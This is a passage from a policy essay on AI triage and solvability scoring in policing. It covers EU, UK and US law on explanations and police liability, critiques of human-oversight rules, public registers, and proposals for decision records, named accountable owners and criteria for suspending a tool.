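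Two entries on that list concern victims. One covers AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police and other first responders. The other covers AI that law enforcement uses to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. VioGén would fit the second, if a fixed sum of weighted answers counts as AI. A solvability tool does not clearly fit either entry, so the man with the split lip might have no right to an explanation even if the pub were in Madrid. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The guidelines may eventually settle such questions.

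It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and the amendment that took effect in July did not postpone Article 86. But it did postpone the rules that classify these uses as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. Article 86 depends on that classification, so the right probably has little practical effect before then.

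The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, exempts systems already in use unless their design changes significantly after the new date, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. VioGén-2 was already running, so this later deadline could apply to it, although Spain's own rules already require officers to explain the risk level to each woman.

### American complainants

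Crime victims in the United States can rarely get a court to order police to investigate or prosecutors to bring charges. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), a mother wanted Texas to prosecute her child's father for not paying support. The Supreme Court held that a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes somebody else.

Congress later gave victims of federal crimes a right to confer with prosecutors. But in *In re Wild* (2021), a case brought by one of Jeffrey Epstein's victims, a federal appeals court held that victims cannot sue to enforce that right before prosecutors file charges. If police shelve a report at the start, no charges follow, so under that ruling the victim could not sue.

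Discrimination claims are different, since the Constitution forbids police to withhold protection from someone because of race. To prove that a triage tool led to this, a complainant would probably need error rates for each group, which the department may not have calculated. State public records laws may at least let her obtain the tool's documentation. Otherwise she depends largely on the department's policies and local politics. The man in the English case also has weak remedies, but a court would normally accept that he is entitled to bring the claim.

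### What a usable notice would contain

None of these laws stops a force from telling complainants more than it has to. The British government plans a public register of police AI tools, which would list each tool's purpose and risks, according to Katz. It could tell the man that his force uses a triage tool, but not what the tool did with his report. For that he needs a notice about his own case, such as this invented one:

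> We have closed your report of an assault on 6 March without passing it to an investigator. Our software estimated that we were unlikely to find the person who hit you. Priya Shah, a case assessor, read your report and agreed. We recorded that you rang the next day and that you want a prosecution. We have no record of the attacker's name, a camera or a witness. If any of this is wrong or incomplete, please ring us or reply, today if you can, because camera systems often delete their footage. We can provide an interpreter. A different assessor, who will not see the software's advice, will read your report within two working days and ring you with a decision.

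The second paragraph is the most useful, because the man can see from it that the assessor missed the camera. He could not have spotted the mistake from a general statement that "we considered the available evidence". The force should send the notice on the day it files the report, since he could lose the footage if the force waits the full five working days.

The second assessor has to be free to override the cut-off. Otherwise she would add the camera and the friend, see that the score was still too low, and close the report again. She should be able to ask a colleague to spend half an hour watching the footage before anyone decides whether the case is solvable.

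If the report concerns domestic abuse, a message on a shared phone could put the victim in danger. The Code already requires the police to confirm a report in a way that does not risk her safety, and a notice about a danger score needs the same care. It would usually be better for an officer to tell her in person.

### Does explaining the factors invite gaming?

Forces may worry that complainants who know how their answers affect the score will change them to raise it. Under Kent's formula, the most effective lie would be to name a suspect, which would raise the man's original score from 0.06 to 0.67 and lead the software to advise allocating the report. It would also be the most harmful lie, because the police might question or arrest an innocent person.

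Other changes are harmless or even helpful. A complainant who learns that camera footage counts and asks the landlord to save it has provided evidence that an officer can check. Someone who lies about the date could get past the 28-day threshold but would risk their credibility if the case went to court. Knowingly making a false report is also an offence.

Willingness to support a prosecution is harder to deal with. If a woman with a named suspect learns that agreeing to support a prosecution would raise her score from 0.16 to 0.67, she may agree and withdraw later. That could waste an officer's time, but it is hard to call it cheating if she was undecided. I worry more that the notice could push a frightened woman to agree just to get an officer to visit. The notice should say that she can change her mind and can get help with her safety whatever she decides.

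Keeping the weights secret would not prevent much of this. Kent's weights have been public since 2020, and most people can guess that the police would like a suspect's name. A force could reasonably tell complainants which facts it recorded and leave the exact weights and cut-off out of individual notices. It should still give the weights to inspectors and independent researchers, who need them to test the tool.

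### Reasons, human contact and acceptance

Research on procedural justice, associated particularly with the psychologist Tom Tyler, has generally found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they had a chance to put their case and think the authority treated them fairly. Much of this research relies on surveys, which cannot easily show whether fair treatment causes acceptance. It also often concerns people the police have stopped, rather than victims whose reports the police have closed.

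The Dutch fraud experiments are closer to triage, and explanations made participants more willing to follow the software's advice. But the advice was about whether to file a report, and the participants had not suffered the fraud in the scenarios they judged. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how real victims react to learning that the police have closed their cases.

There is less evidence about whether it helps complainants to hear the decision from a person. Catch22, a charity that works with victims, wants the new Code to go further on in-person contact as services move online. Its view is based on experience rather than a test, but a force could test this with little staff time by choosing at random which complainants get a telephone call as well as the written notice. A five-minute call for each of the 4,520 reports that Kent's tool did not automatically allocate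 in its first six months would have taken about 380 hours, less than half of one full-time job over that period, not counting unanswered calls.

The force should measure more than complainants' satisfaction, because a kind officer might persuade them to accept a decision to close their report even when it was wrong. It should also record how many complainants corrected a fact, how many reports it reopened, and how many of those it solved.

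Challenges can help the force find its own mistakes. At the rate in Kent's random check, about 30 of those 4,520 reports, or one in 150, were solvable. Suppose 5% of the complainants, 226 people, replied to the notice, and ten of them had solvable cases. Then about one in 23 challenged reports would be solvable, so investigating those would find missed cases much more efficiently than investigating reports at random. These response figures are invented, but some improvement over random selection seems likely because victims often know things the assessor does not.

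The force would still need a random audit as well as the challenges, because some people will not reply. If people who needed an interpreter to report a crime almost never challenge a closure, the force should ring some of them and ask why.

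## Deciding who answers for a closed report

Suppose nobody reopens the report of the man with the split lip. Three weeks later, the same attacker fractures another customer's skull outside the same pub. Detectives arrest him and learn that a barman would have recognised him from the first night's footage, which the pub has since recorded over. The second victim's family wants to know who was responsible for closing the first report.

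At least seven people helped to bring this about, and each can point to someone else:

| | What they did | Whom they can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Call handler | Put the friend and the camera at the end of a long note | The assessor, who should have read it all |
| Case assessor | Missed the end of the note and accepted the advice to file | The supervisor, who expected 30 reports an hour |
| Supervisor | Set that pace to clear a backlog | The chief constable, who had cut the team |
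| Chief constable | Bought the tool and left its cut-off at 0.5 | The supplier, who promised few missed cases, and the assessor, who had the final say |
| Supplier | Sold the tool with 0.5 as the default | The force, which could have changed it |
| Designer | Gave camera evidence a fifth of the weight of a named suspect | The force's past cases, which produced the weights |
| Legislator | Passed no specific rules on triage tools | Chief constables, who decide how to run their forces |

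Each excuse is partly true. Some of these people could not have changed the outcome by doing better alone. If the assessor had read the whole note, the score would still have been far below the cut-off. If the chief constable had ordered staff to watch any available footage before scoring a case, nobody would have watched this footage, because the assessor had not noticed the camera. Both changes were needed to identify the attacker and get the report above the cut-off.

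An inquiry that looks for a single mistake that caused the closure may therefore clear everyone, or blame the assessor because her mistake is the easiest to see. It would do better to ask what each person was supposed to do and whether they did it. This is possible only if the force assigned those duties beforehand.

### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the habit of blaming operators for systems they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of those systems. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

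One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument showed them the level of cooling water directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging but had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

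Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but objects that the blame they received was out of proportion to their control. She saw the same risk for the safety driver of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors later decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

An assessor using a tool like Kent's is in a similar position. The closure is in her name, although she does not see the score behind the recommendation and did not choose the weights, the cut-off or the pace of work. But Elish's argument fits best after a disaster, when journalists and lawyers look for someone to blame. Most wrongly closed reports cause no scandal, so an assessor is more likely never to hear about her mistakes than to be blamed for choices other people made.

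In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the campaign group Liberty calls for a named, accountable person behind every AI-assisted decision. If forces always name the assessor, this rule would make the assessor answer for failures they had little control over. It would work better if forces also had to name whoever set the cut-off and the workload.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world and found two flaws. First, most evidence suggests people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so a human check offers little protection. Second, because the check appears to offer protection, governments can adopt tools they would otherwise have to defend, and then blame staff when something goes wrong.

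In Green's police example, Detroit officers wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The three companies behind the system also blamed its operators. But the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the detective because they had put the system into use.

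Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, the agency writes a report showing that the tool suits the decision and is accurate and fair, and that staff can oversee it in practice. The evidence should include experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff who will use the tool. The more a decision depends on judgement about the individual case, the less Green would let an algorithm influence it. Second, the agency publishes the report and may not use the tool until a public review approves it. After approval, the agency keeps monitoring how staff respond to the tool, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

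Kent published its formula and later tested its closures at random, which is more than most forces have done. Still, it would probably have failed Green's first stage, because it had not shown that staff decided better with the tool than without it.

The Colorado child-protection trial, which came out after Green's article, suggests that human oversight can work, although conditions there were more favourable than at a police desk. Green had allowed for such a result, calling it an open question how far better design could improve oversight.

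Another reply is that while a force waits for approval, its officers go on closing reports under unwritten rules that nobody has approved either. Green is right that rejecting an algorithm does not mean keeping things as they are, but a force with a backlog has to close some reports right away. It would be fairer to hold the tool and the existing practice to the same standard.

Public approval could also give a bad tool false legitimacy, as Green says human oversight does. A council might approve a tool because its supplier reports "only 3% false negatives", without asking what the 3% is a share of. The people whose reports the tool ranks low, such as residents of a homeless hostel, may have little say in the review. These risks seem to be reasons to give reviewers independent test results and seek out those people, rather than skip the review.

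Green adds that even perfect human oversight would legitimise inherently unjust tools, and counts police facial recognition among them. That argument is weaker for triage, because a force that cannot investigate every report has to rank them somehow.

### When courts hold police liable for inaction

At 2.29 one morning in August 2009, Joanna Michael dialled 999 and said her ex-boyfriend had bitten her ear and would be back any minute to hit her. According to the transcript, she also said he had threatened to kill her, but the call handler later said she had heard "hit". Gwent Police received the call, graded it for an immediate response and passed it to South Wales Police, whose area she lived in, without mentioning a threat to kill. South Wales Police downgraded it to a response within 60 minutes, although the nearest station was five or six minutes from her home. At 2.43 she rang again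 and screamed. When officers arrived at 2.51, her ex-boyfriend had stabbed her to death.

In *Michael and others v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the UK Supreme Court decided by five to two that Joanna Michael's family could not sue the police for negligence. Lord Toulson, for the majority, relied on the general rule that people are not liable for harm caused by someone else. He doubted that the threat of lawsuits would improve police work, and did not want it to influence police priorities. Lord Kerr, dissenting, thought the police should owe a duty when someone has told them of serious and urgent danger that they could safely prevent. All seven judges let a separate claim, based on the right to life, go to trial. One question for that trial was whether the call handler should have heard Michael say "kill".

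The majority's reasoning does not depend on who or what graded the call, so a family suing for negligence would probably do no better if software had downgraded it. The right-to-life claim is different, because it depends on what the police knew or ought to have known. The government does not currently support using AI to answer 999 calls, but it is funding AI that transcribes them. A transcript containing the word "kill" would make it hard for a force to say it had no warning, even if nobody read it. If the software wrongly transcribed the word as "hit", the error could mislead everyone who handled the call afterwards.

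A force might also be liable for automated messages that no member of staff wrote. The court found that the police had not taken on a special responsibility for Michael, partly because the call handler had not promised how quickly officers would come or told her to stay at home. A chatbot that writes "Stay where you are, an officer will be with you in ten minutes" does both.

The police can also be liable for failing to investigate. John Worboys, a London taxi driver, sexually assaulted many women between 2003 and 2008. Two of them won compensation from the police, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision in *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v DSD and another* (2018). The police had failed to write down names and vehicle details, interview a witness promptly, collect CCTV footage and link the women's complaints.

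Lord Kerr held that human rights law requires the police to investigate seriously violent crimes effectively, and that victims can claim compensation for conspicuous and substantial failures, but not for simple errors. He did not expect every burglary, car theft or fraud to lead to a successful claim. The split lip would almost certainly be too minor as well.

In cases of sufficiently serious violence, this ruling is a problem for a force that relies on solvability scores. The duty is one of means, not result, so the police must take reasonable steps to secure evidence whether or not they catch anyone. A solvability score predicts the result, so it would be a poor defence for a force that closed a serious assault case without collecting the footage, particularly if the score was low because nobody had collected it.

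The judges disagreed about whether mistakes in a single investigation were enough. Lord Hughes thought that victims had to show a flaw in the structure of policing, though he found one in this case. That disagreement may matter less with software, because a formula that closes reports of serious assault does so every time and is itself part of the structure. Excluding serious assaults from the tool, as Kent did, helps only if staff recognise them.

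American victims have less protection. In June 1999, Jessica Gonzales's estranged husband took their three daughters in breach of a restraining order. Under the order, police "shall arrest" him or seek a warrant if they had good reason to think he had broken it. She contacted the police repeatedly over several hours, and they told her to wait. Her husband killed all three girls. In *Town of Castle Rock, Colorado v. Jessica Gonzales* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled seven to two that she had no constitutionally protected interest in having the police enforce the order.

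A court order saying "shall arrest" did not give Gonzales a right to police enforcement, so a department's own rule that top-ranked calls get an officer within ten minutes is unlikely to create one. But other laws sometimes help victims get compensation. In 2022 the US government agreed to pay about $127.5 million, without admitting fault, to settle claims over the Parkland school shooting. FBI staff had closed a telephone tip about the gunman weeks before the attack.

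These cases were all claims against public authorities. If software contributed to the failure, the force would usually have to pay and then try to recover the money from the supplier under their contract. The force should therefore check the contract's liability terms before buying the tool.

### What outsiders can find out

When someone asked Norfolk Constabulary about its burglary solvability algorithm, the force revealed how many cases the algorithm had analysed but refused the rest of the request because answering would cost too much. The ICO's *Norfolk Constabulary* (2019) upheld the refusal. It also found that the force had broken the law by not helping the requester to narrow the request, but ordered no further action. Police can refuse requests that would take more than 18 hours of staff time to answer, so a force that keeps poor records can more easily refuse questions about them.

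Researchers have had to piece together which AI tools the police use. A team that includes Northumbria University found no single public list of the AI used across criminal justice. The team's map covers 70 uses in England and Wales, at least 27 of them active, according to Statewatch's *England and Wales*. One system predicts "investigative success for minor, non-domestic assault and public order offences" and appears to be Kent's.

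Britain already has a public register for government algorithms, but only central government has to use it. Police entries are voluntary and rare. Hampshire and Thames Valley police submitted one for a tool to help officers judge risk in domestic abuse cases. An entry can describe what a tool is for and who owns it, but it doesn't show how often the tool is wrong in daily use.

The government promised a separate registry of police AI, with a first version due by autumn 2026. According to the official factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the registry will list what each tool does, why the police use it, its risks and how the police reduce those risks. But the government expects the registry to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, so a force may be able to leave out details that it could refuse to release under that law.

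It is also unclear whether forces have to take part. The policing minister, Jones, said in *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI* that all forces "will need to complete" it. The factsheet, published a day earlier, states only that the government expects them to and will act if they do not.

U.S. federal agencies publish inventories of their AI systems. The Justice Department's 2023 inventory included the FBI's Threat Intake Processing System, which scores tips from the public so that people review the highest-scoring ones first. The entry was a short description without error rates. The inventories do not cover city and county police, who receive most crime reports.

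### PoliceAI and the other overseers

The British government launched PoliceAI, a national centre based at the College of Policing, in June 2026. It has at least £75 million over three years to test AI tools, issue guidance and help forces adopt them. The government's announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, quotes a former head of counter-terrorism policing welcoming the centre as "a single accountable body".

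Chief officers decide when to use AI and answer to their elected police and crime commissioners, whose posts the government plans to abolish and replace. PoliceAI does not judge whether using a tool is ethical, make operational decisions based on a tool's output or run the models that forces use every day. Its director answers to the College, which answers to the Home Secretary.

Jones said that most AI products rely on the same few underlying models, so PoliceAI would check each model once on behalf of all forces. This would save money and help small forces that could not test a model themselves. But a triage tool's errors also depend on each force's cut-off, its data and how its staff fill in the form. Each force therefore still has to test the whole process itself, and under the Bridges judgment it cannot delegate its equality duty.

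PoliceAI also has to promote the tools it tests. Jones wants to free up at least six million hours of police time by the end of 2028, and according to Statewatch, the College's chief executive wants to evaluate tools rigorously and then "spread them like wildfire". A centre under that pressure may be slow to tell forces to stop using a tool. The Northumbria team recommended independent national evaluation of police AI, not just of facial recognition.

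The inspectorate, HMICFRS, is more independent, but it can only publish findings and recommend changes. Norfolk police, for instance, could respond to the inspectorate's recommendation on allocation without giving the figure.

Local ethics committees also have only an advisory role. The best known, in the West Midlands, publishes its advice. In 2020 it declined to support further work on a tool for predicting serious violence, after the force found that a coding error had made the tool look much more accurate than it was. A committee can ask useful questions before a tool is launched, but it is unlikely to notice a problem in daily use unless the force gives it regular figures.

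These arrangements may change. In November 2026, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including AI triage of non-emergency calls. They asked what governance is needed and invited evidence until 3 February (*New inquiry*, 2026).

### A record for each decision

Whoever ends up in charge of oversight will need to know what happened to individual reports. The minimum record has six items, shown here for the pub assault:

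| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Assault formula 3.2, cut-off 0.5 |
| Inputs | Prompt report: yes. Victim supports prosecution: yes. Named suspect: no. Camera: blank. Witness: blank |
| Score | 0.06 |
| Recommendation | File, shown at 10.14 |
| Human decision | Filed by Priya Shah at 10.15 |
| Reason | "No lines of enquiry" |

The form should distinguish "no" from a blank, because a blank means nobody answered the question. The record shows that Shah left two questions blank and filed the report within a minute. If her colleagues' records look the same, the problem is probably the pace of work.

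The force can also recalculate each score from the stored inputs, which would quickly reveal a fault like the one that showed wrong scores to American child-protection staff. If a later version turns out to be faulty, the force can find every report it affected. The force could answer questions like those put to Norfolk in minutes.

The force should keep these records for several years and limit who can see them. Human rights claims normally have a one-year time limit, but courts can extend it. One of the women who sued over Worboys was attacked in 2003, and police did not identify her as one of his victims until 2008.

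### Named owners

A list of owners should settle, before anything goes wrong, who answers for what. Titles vary between forces, but it could look like this:

- The chief constable owns the decision to use the tool and what it ranks by, and answers to the commissioner.
- An assistant chief constable owns the cut-off, and signs a note of the error rates they saw before setting it.
- The head of analysis owns the formula and its testing, including anything the supplier changes.
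- The control room manager owns the accuracy of the inputs.
- The head of the investigation unit owns reviewers' workload and training.
- The assessor owns what she could reasonably have noticed in the time she had.
- An auditor outside these teams owns the random checks and reports directly to the commissioner.

The supplier needs a named contact too, with a contractual duty to report known faults and hand over test results. When an owner leaves, the force should name a successor the same day.

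### When to suspend the tool

The force should write down in advance what would make it stop using the tool, since managers who have come to rely on the savings may otherwise find reasons to carry on. Some faults justify stopping at once:

- The recalculated scores do not match the ones staff saw.
- The supplier has changed the model and the force has not tested the new version.
- Staff cannot override the advice, or the software has stopped saving records.
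- The tool is filing reports that it should exclude, such as domestic abuse.
- A random audit shows that the share of missed cases is above the limit the force set.

Other signs call for an urgent review, which may end in suspension. One is a large gap between groups in missed cases. Another is live results that differ greatly from the tests, as they did in Kent. Such a gap does not prove that the tool is missing too many cases, but someone should have to explain it within weeks.

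A death or serious injury after a filed report should also lead to a review within days, because the review may find a fault that affects other reports, such as a missing question about weapons. One missed case does not show that a tool is faulty, since even an accurate tool will miss some.

A force that suspends the software needs another way to sort reports. Staff should also reread the reports that the faulty version filed, starting with the newest, because some footage may still exist. If the tool scores danger, victims should keep their current protection until an officer has reassessed them. A force could practise by sorting reports by hand for one day every few months. If staff cannot manage that, the force cannot realistically suspend the tool.
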